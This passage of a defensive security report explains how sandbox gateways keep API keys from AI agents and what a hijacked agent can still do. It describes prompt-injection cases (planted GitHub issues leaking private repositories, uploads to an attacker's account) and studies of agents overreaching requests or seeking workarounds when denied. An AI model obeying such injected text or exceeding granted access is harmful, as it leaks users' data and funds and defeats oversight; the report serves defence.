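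## How a gateway makes calls with keys the agent never holds

A gap in a sandbox's network rules does less harm if the sandbox contains no keys worth stealing. A company can keep its keys outside the sandbox, in a gateway that adds them to the agent's calls to outside services. The company gives the agent's software a placeholder instead of each key, and the placeholder is useless to anyone who steals it. The shopping-cart agent can then use the payment service without having the payments key.

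OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends this arrangement for keys to other companies' services. It warns that keeping a key in a secrets manager, a program for storing keys safely, doesn't help if the key is then copied into the agent's environment, where code the agent writes can read it. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, points out that an agent usually needs only to make the call, whereas a human developer may need to see the key to work out why a new connection fails.

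### One refund request from start to finish

Suppose the company moves the payments key from the project's configuration file to a gateway on the developer's computer, and leaves a placeholder in the file. The agent then runs the refund tests. Docker's *Architecture* sets out the path of such a request in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine. With the encryption steps included, the request travels like this:

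1. The test program reads the placeholder as if it were the key, puts it in the authorization header and tries to open an encrypted connection to the payment service.
2. The sandbox's network sends the connection to the gateway.
3. The gateway presents a certificate in the payment service's name. The test program accepts it and sends the request, which the gateway decrypts.
4. The gateway checks that its rules permit this destination, and looks up the key that belongs to it.
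5. The gateway replaces the authorization header with one that contains the real key.
6. The gateway opens a second encrypted connection, this time to the real payment service, forwards the request and records it in a log.
7. The reply comes back through the gateway to the test program.

With invented values, the request changes as follows:

| Part of the request | Leaving the sandbox | Arriving at the payment service |
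|---|---|---|
| Destination | api.payments.example | api.payments.example |
| Authorization header | Bearer placeholder-4471 | Bearer test-key-c82f19 |
| Content | Refund 12.50 euros on order 1093 | Refund 12.50 euros on order 1093 |
| Certificate the sender accepted | One issued by the gateway | The payment service's own |

The gateway passes on the order number and the amount exactly as the test program wrote them. If a hijacked agent asked for a fraudulent refund, the gateway would attach a valid key to that request too.

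The network has to force connections through the gateway because some programs ignore proxy settings. Many programs read a proxy's address from an environment variable, but others connect directly, and an agent with a shell can run either kind. LangSmith's gateway therefore intercepts traffic in the network, as Loganathan explains. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a setup in which all ordinary connections pass through a proxy on the developer's computer, but only programs that use the proxy settings get keys added to their requests. A program that ignores those settings still can't bypass the network rules, but its request would reach the payment service with the placeholder in it, and the service would reject it.

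Encryption normally prevents any program in the middle from reading or changing a header, so the gateway has to decrypt the request first, as Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* notes. A program that opens an encrypted connection asks the server to prove its identity with a certificate, and accepts the certificate only if a certificate authority it trusts has signed it. The sandbox also trusts an authority that belongs to the gateway, so the gateway can issue a certificate for any site the agent contacts. Attackers use the same technique to spy on traffic, and Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) calls the design a man-in-the-middle.

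Anyone who obtained the authority's private key could impersonate any website to the programs that trust that authority. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes guarding against this by creating a new, short-lived authority for each sandbox and keeping its private key in a separate process outside the sandbox. If one key leaked, the other sandboxes would be unaffected.

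Gateways also differ in how precisely they match a request to a key. Docker's matches by host, such as GitHub's API. LangSmith's can also match by path, so the company could have it add the GitHub token only to GitHub API requests about repositories.

Gateways also differ in what they do when a key is missing. LangSmith's gateway can fetch a key from the company's own server, and it rejects the agent's request if that server fails to supply one. The gateway of E2B, another sandbox company, forwards the request without the header that would carry the key. The service will probably reject the request, but whatever the agent put in it has already left the sandbox.

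### A gateway for model calls only

The simplest gateways cover a single key. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, programs send their language model requests to a local address, inference.local. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, OpenShell removes any authorization header from the request, along with all other headers except a few approved ones, then adds the model provider's real key and forwards the result. It also replaces the model name with the one the operator has chosen. The request in NVIDIA's sample code therefore works even though it names the model "anything" and gives the key as "unused".

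The fixed model has a small security benefit, since a hijacked agent can't run up the bill by switching to a more expensive one. OpenShell also rejects requests to this address that don't match a known type of model call.

In the shopping-cart case, OpenShell's local address would protect only the model-provider key. The agent would still hold the GitHub token and the payments key, because requests to other hosts go through ordinary network rules, which allow or block them without adding a key. These unprotected keys are more dangerous to lose, since a thief with the model-provider key can use the model at the company's expense, while a thief with the GitHub token may be able to change the company's code.

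NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* could mislead a buyer. It begins by claiming that agents never see the real keys for external services, but its more detailed explanation makes that claim only for model calls. For GitHub and GitLab, it says that OpenShell puts each service's environment variables into the sandbox. A company should check what those variables contain before it assumes that the agent can't read its GitHub token.

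### An intercepting proxy for many services

Docker's gateway follows the seven steps above for any service the shopping-cart company registers. Docker's *Manage credentials* lists GitHub and ten AI providers or coding tools that work without further set-up, so the company could use the gateway for its model-provider key and GitHub token without registering either service. The developer stores each key in her operating system's password store, and programs in the sandbox get a placeholder such as "proxy-managed".

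The list contains no payment service. To cover the payments key, the company would have to write a package that describes the service to Docker, or register the key as a "custom secret" by naming the host, the environment variable and the header that the service reads. Docker then generates a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key wherever it appears in that header. Docker still describes custom secrets as experimental.

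The proxy adds keys only to encrypted requests, and only in headers. Some services require the caller to compute a signature from the key. A program that holds only a placeholder can't do this, so a few keys have to stay inside the sandbox.

Installing a gateway doesn't delete old copies of a key. The company keeps its payments key in the project folder, which Docker Sandboxes shares with the sandbox by default. In Docker's "clone mode", the agent works on its own copy of the project and can't change the original, but it can still read the original, including configuration files that Git ignores. Unless the developer removes the real key from the folder, the agent can read it there and bypass the gateway.

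### A broker that authenticates for the agent

With a connector broker, the agent names a service and the broker handles all the authentication. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Security Vault, which the AI company Corvic sells. For each service, the vault stores a connector, a record of the service's address, the key and the header the key goes in. The agent's code receives only a list of connector names. It sends a request with no key or placeholder, and Corvic's software adds the key if the request is going to the connector's address.

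Anthropic built a broker for Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's computers. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first version of the service put the harness, the keys and the code written by Claude into a single container. To get the keys, an attacker only had to inject an instruction that made Claude read its own environment. The attacker could then use the keys to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

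Anthropic moved the keys out of the sandbox. When Claude calls an outside tool, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching key from a vault and calls the service, so neither the sandbox nor the harness has the key. Anthropic had considered giving the keys narrower permissions, but decided that this would depend on guessing what a model can't do with a limited key, and that such guesses become less reliable as models improve.

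Anthropic handles Git separately, using the project's access token during sandbox setup to copy the code and configure the connection to the remote repository. The agent can then download and upload changes without handling the token.

The harness in Managed Agents also runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need a model provider's key. A gateway for model calls is useful only when the harness runs inside the sandbox, as it does with many coding agents on developers' own machines.

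A broker can be easier to control than an intercepting proxy because it receives a named operation with its arguments and can check both. But agents with a shell often use command-line programs that expect a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced placeholder keys for these programs. The real key is added only to requests to domains the customer has approved. Managed Agents now combines a broker with an intercepting proxy.

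| Gateway | Model-provider key | GitHub token | Payments key |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell's local model address | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Docker Sandboxes | Covered | Covered for a list of GitHub hosts | Covered if the company registers it |
| Corvic's vault | Covered with a connector | Covered with a connector | Covered with a connector |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Not needed in the sandbox | Handled during set-up, or through the vault | Covered if the company registers it |

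### What an attacker can no longer do

An injected instruction can still lead the agent to open the configuration file, but the agent will find only the placeholder. This protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections, so repeated attempts don't weaken it. It also works against a malicious package that searches the sandbox for keys after the agent installs it, an attack that needs no prompt injection.

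Keys also leak by accident. An agent looking for the cause of a failed test may print all its environment variables, and the harness then adds the output to the prompt and sends it to the model provider. The agent may also upload a configuration file containing a key along with its bug fix. Kenney and colleagues list conversation histories, memory files, generated code and error reports as other places where copies of a key build up. They cite GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting such leaks and counted 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024. If the agent has only a placeholder, these copies are useless to an attacker.

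The attacker also can't use a placeholder from his own computer, because the payment service has no record of it. The placeholder works only in requests sent from the agent's sandbox through the gateway, so it becomes useless once the sandbox shuts down. Until then, a hijacked agent can still misuse the key through the gateway.

The company can shorten that period. Cloudflare and Vercel let a program change the gateway's rules while the sandbox is running. In Vercel's example, the gateway adds a GitHub token while the sandbox downloads code, then blocks the network before any untrusted code runs. The shopping-cart company could make the payments key available only while the refund tests run, but an agent hijacked before the tests could still misuse the key while they run.

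Finally, the agent can't send the real key to an unrelated server. If the gateway has a rule only for the payment service, a request to the attacker's server either fails or arrives with the placeholder still in it. This protection depends on naming the allowed hosts for each key, which Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* strongly recommends. It also describes an "unrestricted" setting for customers who can't list the hosts in advance. With that setting, the gateway would put the real key into a request to any server the sandbox can reach.

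### When the attacker brings his own key

In PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, the hijacked agent uploaded a confidential document to Anthropic's API using the attacker's own key, not a stolen one.

A gateway that overwrites the authorization header prevents an agent from using an attacker's key to upload a document to the attacker's account. The gateway replaces any key the agent puts in the header with the company's, so the document goes to the company's own account, where the attacker can't open it. Vercel gives this as a reason for overwriting headers in its sandboxes. OpenShell and E2B also discard a key supplied by code in the sandbox.

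Swapping a placeholder for a key offers less protection than overwriting the whole header. Docker's custom secrets and Anthropic's keys for command-line programs both rely on finding the placeholder in the request. If the header contains the attacker's key instead, there is nothing to replace, and going by the documented behaviour, the request would go through unchanged. So even if the shopping-cart company protects its payments key from theft, its agent could still send data to the attacker's account at the payment service.

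Overwriting can also miss a key, because some services accept keys in more than one header or in the web address. The gateway has to overwrite or reject a key in any of these places. Docker's gateway doesn't change the agent's own headers on unencrypted requests. Overwriting also doesn't help when anyone can read what the company's own account publishes, such as a comment on a public GitHub issue.

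### Replacing keys, limiting calls and keeping a log

A company that suspects a leak has to replace the key, and without a gateway it must first find every copy, which can be difficult. *Caging the Agents*, which describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, reports an audit that found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file. On another agent's machine, any program could read the file containing all of that agent's keys. The paper's remedy is to run a small gateway beside each agent to hold its keys.

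With a central gateway, the company changes the key once. Cloudflare says every request uses the new key immediately, while NVIDIA says there is a delay of about five seconds. Anthropic's announcement says running sessions use the new key on their next call, but its documentation says only that sessions check for changes periodically. When Docker's gateway fetches keys from an outside password manager, it keeps a copy for 55 minutes by default. In an emergency, the company should therefore also cancel the old key at the payment service, which works whatever the gateway has stored.

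A gateway can use temporary tokens instead of holding a long-lived key. LangSmith's gateway can fetch a token from the company's own server, add it to the request and reuse it for a set time. A sandbox could also exchange proof of its identity for a temporary token without a gateway, but Cloudflare notes that many services don't support this directly.

A gateway can also limit the agent's calls, since they all pass through it. The one in *Caging the Agents* restricts how often an agent can call a service and how much data it can send. Neither restriction limits spending directly, but capping the number of calls also caps spending if each call has a maximum cost. For example, if the payment service rejects refunds above 50 euros and the gateway allows 20 refund requests a day, a hijacked agent can refund at most 1,000 euros a day. To cap the total directly, the gateway would have to read the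 amount in each request. It could, because it decrypts the requests, but someone would have to write a separate rule for each service.

The gateway's log is outside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't erase the record of its calls. Docker describes a log that summarises the requests the gateway allowed and blocked. This would reveal an attempt to contact an unfamiliar server, but it might not show which of a dozen permitted calls to GitHub published something confidential. A log of complete requests would show that, but it would also contain the real keys and customers' data. Kenney and colleagues advise removing authorization headers, cookies and any secrets in web addresses, while keeping the name of the connector and the gateway's decision.

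These benefits all come from keeping the keys in one place, which also means that a flaw in the gateway could expose every key at once.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

Most claims that an agent can't reach its keys come from vendors' documentation. Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, tested the claim on their own product on 27 September 2026. They decided what each check should find before running code in Corvic's sandbox. The sandbox had a connector for GitHub in one experiment and a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in the other.

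| What the team checked | Passed |
|---|---|
| The vault adds the key only for the connector's own host | 5 of 5 |
| The process's environment contains no key | 2 of 2 |
| Files and attached folders contain no key | 2 of 2 |
| Unrelated services receive no key | 2 of 2 |
| The agent's code can't observe the key | 2 of 2 |
| The sandbox can't obtain the cloud machine's own credentials | 2 of 2 |
| An authorised call works | 1 of 1 |
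| Total | 16 of 16 |

In the authorised call, code that contained no key sent GitHub a request to identify the account in use, and GitHub returned one. This result is important because a sandbox with no working key or no network connection could have passed every other check.

The team searched 20 environment variables and 12 files where programs often keep keys. They also sent requests to three websites that return a copy of whatever they receive, and none of the copies contained a key. OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error even while the GitHub connector was active, so the vault hadn't sent it the GitHub key. The team then tried two addresses that provide credentials to programs on Google's and Amazon's cloud machines, and neither responded within six seconds.

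One of the two connectors the team tried, the one for FRED, failed to authenticate. The vault was set to put the key in the authorization header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so the call was rejected. The vault stores keys safely but doesn't check that it will send them in the form the service requires. No key leaked, and the team disclosed the failure. It doesn't lower the score of 16 out of 16, because the team scored whether connectors worked separately from security, and the line for authorised calls includes only the call to GitHub.

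Sixteen checks on one day are a small sample, and they leave out several harder cases. The team didn't test what happens when a permitted service redirects a request to another host, or when an attacker controls the permitted service. They searched for keys by their usual formats, so they could have missed a key in an unusual format. They also didn't try to hijack an agent. The checks are reasonable evidence that ordinary code in this sandbox couldn't read or redirect the key, but they don't measure how much harm an injection could still cause.

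The paper offers only its authors' judgement on that. They rated eight threats from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, with and without the vault, and multiplied the two ratings.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Theft of a key by sending it to another host | 20 | 4 |
| Discovery of a key in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
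| A connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived key | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| A badly configured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores can rank threats, but they don't measure risk. A fall from 20 to 4 doesn't mean that theft becomes five times less likely. The order is still believable, because the biggest reductions are for threats in which someone gets hold of the key, which is what the vault is meant to prevent.

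Connectors with too many permissions still have the highest score with the vault, at 15. It is unclear why the score falls at all, since Kenney and colleagues say the vault doesn't narrow what a service lets the key do, so a key that can change data still can. They rate injection at 12 because a hijacked agent loses access to the key but still chooses which calls to make. They say the most valuable next step is to replace that estimate with a measurement by running an established set of injection attacks against agents that use the vault.

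## What a hijacked agent can still do through the gateway

Suppose the shopping-cart company has moved all three keys into a gateway, and the sandbox holds only placeholders. The stranger's issue still hijacks the agent, which asks the payment service for a refund. The request comes from the right sandbox, goes to a permitted host and has the correct format, so the gateway attaches the payments key and forwards it. A refund request from the developer's own tests would look the same. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a confused deputy among AI agents this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The gateway can check whether the agent is authorised, but the request contains nothing to show whether the refund serves the developer or the stranger.

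Fishner writes in *How OneCLI Handles Prompt Injection Risks* that attackers can't steal the key from his gateway, "but they can use it" for as long as they control the agent. Other companies that make gateways often play this down. WorkOS writes of its product Relay that "The agent holds nothing worth stealing", and Desai (2026), in *Secure Access Control for AI Agents*, makes nearly the same claim for a product called Onyx Craft. The claim is true of the keys, but most attackers want a key for the access it gives, and they can still get that access through the agent.

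Context's *Agents with zero credentials* (2026) argues that keeping keys out of the sandbox contains the problem of prompt injection. In its example, a document tells the agent to send out the customer list, and the attack fails because the agent's permissions for that task don't include a bulk export. Limiting permissions works when the attacker wants something the task doesn't need. Context concedes that a captured sandbox can still perform the actions authorised for the task. For an agent that is fixing refunds, those actions may include issuing refunds.

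### One harm for each key

With the GitHub token, a hijacked agent can read private code and publish it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this on GitHub's connector for AI agents, and Willison used the exploit as an example of his lethal trifecta. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in a public project. A planted issue led the agent to read the user's private projects and open a pull request in the public one. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and his salary (all invented for the test). Every call used access the user had granted, so a gateway holding the token would have attached the token to each one.

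Noma Security demonstrated a similar attack in July 2026 on GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own system for running agents on projects. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the attack required only one crafted issue in a public project. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the agent read a private project and pasted its contents into a public comment. GitHub had designed the system to keep agents from accessing secrets, but the attack didn't need any. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, so narrower settings might have prevented the leak.

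The payments key lets the agent issue refunds. If the key works on real orders, an attacker who has bought something from the company could get a refund and keep the goods. The agent might also look up other customers' orders, if the key permits it.

The model-provider key lets the agent spend the company's credit on pointless calls or on work the attacker wants done. This is usually the least serious of the three harms because the company loses only money and can cap the amount.

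### From hosts to contents

A company can reduce these harms by giving the gateway narrower rules. The table starts with the weakest kind, and each row adds to the rules above it.

| What the rule checks | Example for the GitHub token | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Only GitHub's API | Reading or changing anything the token covers |
| Method and path | Reading code and opening pull requests, but not deleting anything | Copying code from a private project into a public one |
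| Repository or account | Only the shopping-cart project | Publishing other private data in that project |
| Content and volume | One pull request per run, with no links or recognisable keys | A back door, or private data in disguise |

A host rule doesn't control which account the agent uses at a permitted service, and the Cowork attack succeeded by exploiting this gap. The gateway that Brightwave built for its financial research agents therefore rejects any request that doesn't carry the token issued to the agent's sandbox.

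The next kind of rule uses the method and path of each web request. The method is the type of action, such as GET for reading or POST for creating, and the path identifies what the action applies to. With an ordinary web API, the gateway can let the agent read issues but block it from deleting a project, without reading the request body. This doesn't work for GraphQL, a query language that GitHub also supports, because all GraphQL requests go to the same path and have the operation in the body. Desai explains that Onyx's gateway reads the body to identify the operation. If it recognises the service but not the action, it refers the decision to a person. A gateway that can't read these requests should block them, because otherwise an agent could use GraphQL to get around the path rules.

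Restricting which repositories or accounts the agent can reach does more to limit theft. GitHub's ordinary API puts the repository's name in the path, where the gateway can check it, and Fishner gives the example of a token that works only on one organisation's projects. For the payments key, the gateway may have to find the order number in the request body. The company could then list the orders that its refund tests use and block refunds on all others. A hijacked agent could still request refunds, but none would reach the attacker.

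For agents that need access to many repositories, Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits each session to one repository. An agent that has opened an issue in a public repository then can't read a private one until a new session starts. This rule would have stopped Invariant's own attack without permanently blocking the agent from any repository.

### A rule set for the GitHub token

To fix the refund bug, the shopping-cart agent has to read one repository and open a pull request there. The company can partly restrict the agent to those actions by limiting its token. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens with more than 50 permissions, each set to no access, read, or read and write. The owner chooses which repositories the token covers. An older "classic" token with the general repository permission covers every private repository its user can access, and it doesn't have to expire.

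Even a fine-grained token permits more than this job requires. The agent has to upload its fix before it can propose it, so the token needs permission to write to the repository's contents as well as to its pull requests. The same permission covers other branches (parallel versions of the code). The gateway can add these rules:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Download this repository and read its issues | Allow |
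| Upload a branch to this repository | Allow, with GitHub set to refuse direct changes to the main branch |
| Open a pull request in this repository | Allow once per run |
| Anything else, including comments, merges, GraphQL and other repositories | Block |

A path rule can restrict uploads to this repository, but it can't protect the main branch because Git puts the branch's name in the body of the upload. The upload rule therefore depends on a setting at GitHub to protect that branch.

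Because the project is public, the gateway can also omit the token from every read-only request. According to GitHub's API reference, for example, a program can list a public project's pull requests without authentication. A request without the token cannot return private code, even if someone later gives the token too many permissions.

Several harms survive these rules:

| Harm | Outcome |
|---|---|
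| The agent copies code from a private repository | Blocked |
| The agent merges its own change | Blocked |
| The agent floods the project with pull requests | Limited to one per run |
| The fix contains a back door | Survives until a reviewer notices it |
| The fix contains private data from the sandbox or another service | Survives |
| The description misleads readers or links to a harmful site | Survives |

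Reviewing the pull request can catch a back door before it reaches users, but the review comes too late to prevent a leak. On a public project, anyone can read a branch as soon as the agent uploads it. To prevent a leak, a person or program would have to inspect the fix before it leaves the sandbox.

A hijacked agent can also leak private data from one service through another, even if each service has sensible rules. If the gateway lets the agent look up orders at the payment service, the agent could put a customer's address in the pull request. This wouldn't break the rules for either key, because each set of rules covers only one service. The company could prevent this by giving the agent a payments key that can access only made-up test orders.

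Not everyone can use this rule set. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, only classic tokens can write to a public repository that belongs neither to the user nor to an organisation the user is in. A volunteer whose agent uploads directly to somebody else's project would therefore need a classic token, which grants much broader access, and only the gateway's rules would restrict how the agent could use it.

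### Checking free text and code

A content rule works well when legitimate values can be defined in advance. For example, the gateway can compare a refund amount with a limit or check that a label is on a list. But a pull request contains free text and code, almost any of which could be legitimate.

GitHub Agentic Workflows checks the agent's output for secrets and can remove web addresses. These checks catch careless leaks and some crude attacks, but they can miss an encoded key. They can also miss a real customer's address in a test file, because it looks like sample data. Limiting the output's length doesn't help much either, because a limit low enough to block an API key would also block most bug fixes. An API key often has fewer than 100 characters, while GitHub's *Safe Outputs* guide gives a limit of 65,000 characters for an issue.

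Back doors are even harder for a filter to detect. One might change a single comparison in the refund code so that it approves refunds it should reject. To recognise this as an attack, a filter would need information about what the company intended the code to do. The company can more easily restrict where the agent makes changes, for example by rejecting any fix that touches the login code, the list of packages or the project's automation files. But this agent has to edit the refund code, where a back door would be most profitable.

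### Dividing the agent's authority

A company can give read and write permissions to separate identities. In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read the project but cannot change it. To open a pull request, it adds a request to a queue. After the agent finishes, other software checks the queue, and a separate job with write permission carries out the requests that pass. By default, the agent can create one pull request per run.

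The delay is useful because the agent has stopped running by the time a check rejects its request, so it can't try a workaround. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents are built to look for another way when someone denies them permission. The queue doesn't guarantee that a person will review the request, though, since GitHub warns that some configurations publish text or merge code automatically. Using separate identities for reading and writing also doesn't prevent a leak like GitLost if the reading identity can open private projects and the writing identity can comment in public.

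Permissions can also change with the task. Context creates a new key for each task. The key covers only the actions granted for that task, works only through Context's gateway, and expires when the session ends. With such a system, an agent correcting a spelling mistake would have no access to the payment service, no matter what it read. The refund bug is a harder case because the developer has to grant refund access to get it fixed. Similarly, Onyx Craft's scheduled jobs use permissions that are approved in advance and apply only while the job runs.

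Spending limits suit the model-provider key best, but a limit per run isn't enough if every new issue starts the agent automatically. With a limit of 5 euros per run, an attacker who files 200 issues can cost the company 1,000 euros. A daily limit of 50 euros would stop the attacker after ten issues. GitHub's guide mentions a daily credit limit that can keep the agent from starting. An attacker could deliberately use up the daily limit and leave the company without its agent until the next day, but that is better than an unlimited bill. Not every gateway has such limits. When Fishner wrote about OneCLI, its rate limits were only planned.

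### How well people review requests

A person who knows what the developer wanted can judge the purpose of a request, which the gateway can't do. In Onyx Craft, an administrator sets each action to "always", "ask" or "deny". If the agent tries to send an email under "ask", the gateway holds the request before adding the key and shows the user the actual recipients, subject and text. If nobody answers, it blocks the request. Desai admits that users start approving requests without looking if they have to decide on every trivial action.

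Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with its classifier.

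Other studies also found high rates of unsafe approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some participants first wrote standing rules, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and so had to decide most cases anyway. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, about 60% of those the group faced, and 133 of the 148 went ahead because the participant approved them. People who reviewed every action individually did about 20 percentage points better but still let through roughly 40%. The agent overreached by itself, without an attacker trying to make its requests look innocent.

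People also seem to review code less carefully as they do more of it, which matters for the back door in the refund fix. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Reviewers may have changed partly because the agents had earned their trust, but a reviewer who comments less is also less likely to notice one altered comparison.

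### When the reviewer sees only what the agent presents

An attentive reviewer can still approve an attack if the approval prompt doesn't show what the command will do. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If that command runs a script, approving it approves everything in the script, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A hijacked agent can therefore write a harmless-looking command and put the attack in the file it runs.

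The harm may also lie in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

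The team had 80 volunteers judge such requests, 20 with each of four displays. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
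| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. When the violation depended on several steps, reviewers made 7 wrong approvals out of 30 with each of those two displays. The records behind these displays came from a monitor that the agent couldn't alter, a protection reviewers don't have when they rely on the agent's own summary.

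For a refund, the gateway can show the reviewer the true order number and amount because it reads them from the request. But the agent supplies the reason for the refund, and a hijacked agent can invent one. The reviewer's approval adds little protection if she reads only the agent's explanation. She would have to check the company's own records to see whether the customer had returned anything.

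Software can do some of this work. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant permission prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

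People seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The shopping-cart company could therefore let the agent run its tests without asking, and have it ask only before refunding real orders or publishing anything.

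## How gateways expose the keys they hold

Rules that limit a hijacked agent's calls don't protect the company if the gateway sends the key to an attacker. A gateway is a program, so a bad setting, a faulty update or a bug can expose the keys it holds. In 2026, researchers found that gateways and the platforms around them could leak keys they were supposed to protect, sometimes without a hijacked agent.

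### A key sent to the wrong server

Docker promises that real keys never enter its Docker Sandboxes. In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy described how an attacker could still get them. The title is the flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that Docker's software fetches from a registry, a Git project or a local folder. A kit lists the services the agent needs keys for and the hosts that should receive each key. Outsiders can write kits, so Docker prompts the developer to approve the listed services and hosts before the gateway uses her keys. Suppose the shopping-cart developer installs a stranger's kit that lists Anthropic's API as the host for her model-provider key. The address is correct, and she approves.

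The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that Docker's software recorded the hosts a developer had approved for a kit but never read that list again. When a request arrived, the software checked only that the developer had approved the service, then sent the real key to whichever hosts the kit's current version named. A malicious update could therefore name an attacker's server, and the software would send the key there without prompting the developer again.

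Kennedy confirmed this with a dummy key and a server on his own machine. He approved a kit for Anthropic's API alone, replaced it with a version that named his test server, and created a new sandbox. No approval prompt appeared, and the gateway delivered the dummy key to his server in readable form. Deleting a sandbox didn't cancel the approval.

The network rules wouldn't have blocked the request either, because the modified kit could add its own server to the sandbox's allowlist. The log showed that the connection was allowed, but not that the gateway had added a key to it.

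Docker had introduced the flaw on 15 September, in version 0.43.0, along with the approval system. It affected 13 services that share code for adding keys. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* lists them as Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic. By default, Docker makes a stored key available to all of a developer's sandboxes, so a kit in one sandbox could expose a key that all the others were using. Kennedy studied only the version that runs on a developer's computer, and it is unclear whether Docker's cloud sandboxes ever had the flaw.

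Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, eleven weeks after introducing it. Nobody had reported an attack when The Hacker News covered the flaw the next day. Docker now documents separate lists of approved hosts for API keys and for tokens obtained by logging in, so approving a host for one doesn't approve it for the other. A kit that asks for an additional host triggers a new approval prompt.

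Updating doesn't make a leaked key safe again. PCQuest advises developers to replace any key that may have leaked and to check their bills and repository activity. This is sensible because the leak would have been hard to spot in the log, which listed the unfamiliar server among the permitted connections and didn't show that it had received a key.

The published severity ratings look further apart than they are because they use different versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's rating, and The Hacker News reports Kennedy's.

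| Who rated the flaw | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | No published score | 5.6 (medium) |
| Kennedy, Endor Labs | 8.2 (high) | 6.9 (medium) |

Kennedy first scored the flaw 9.3, but lowered the score because the attack arrives in a file the developer fetches rather than directly over the network. On the newer scale, his score and Docker's differ by 1.3 points. Docker's score includes the loss of the key but not harm to other systems, such as the developer's account at the service that issued it. Attackers steal keys to reach such systems, so Kennedy's score is the better guide for a company that uses the product.

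Injected text alone could not exploit this flaw. According to Docker's catalogue entry, the developer must have approved the service earlier and then launched the modified kit. The stranger who wrote the bug report might hijack the agent, but he would also need control of a kit the developer uses. He might get it if she kept the kit in a local folder that the agent could edit, so it is safer to keep the kit somewhere else.

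### The right address and the wrong recipient

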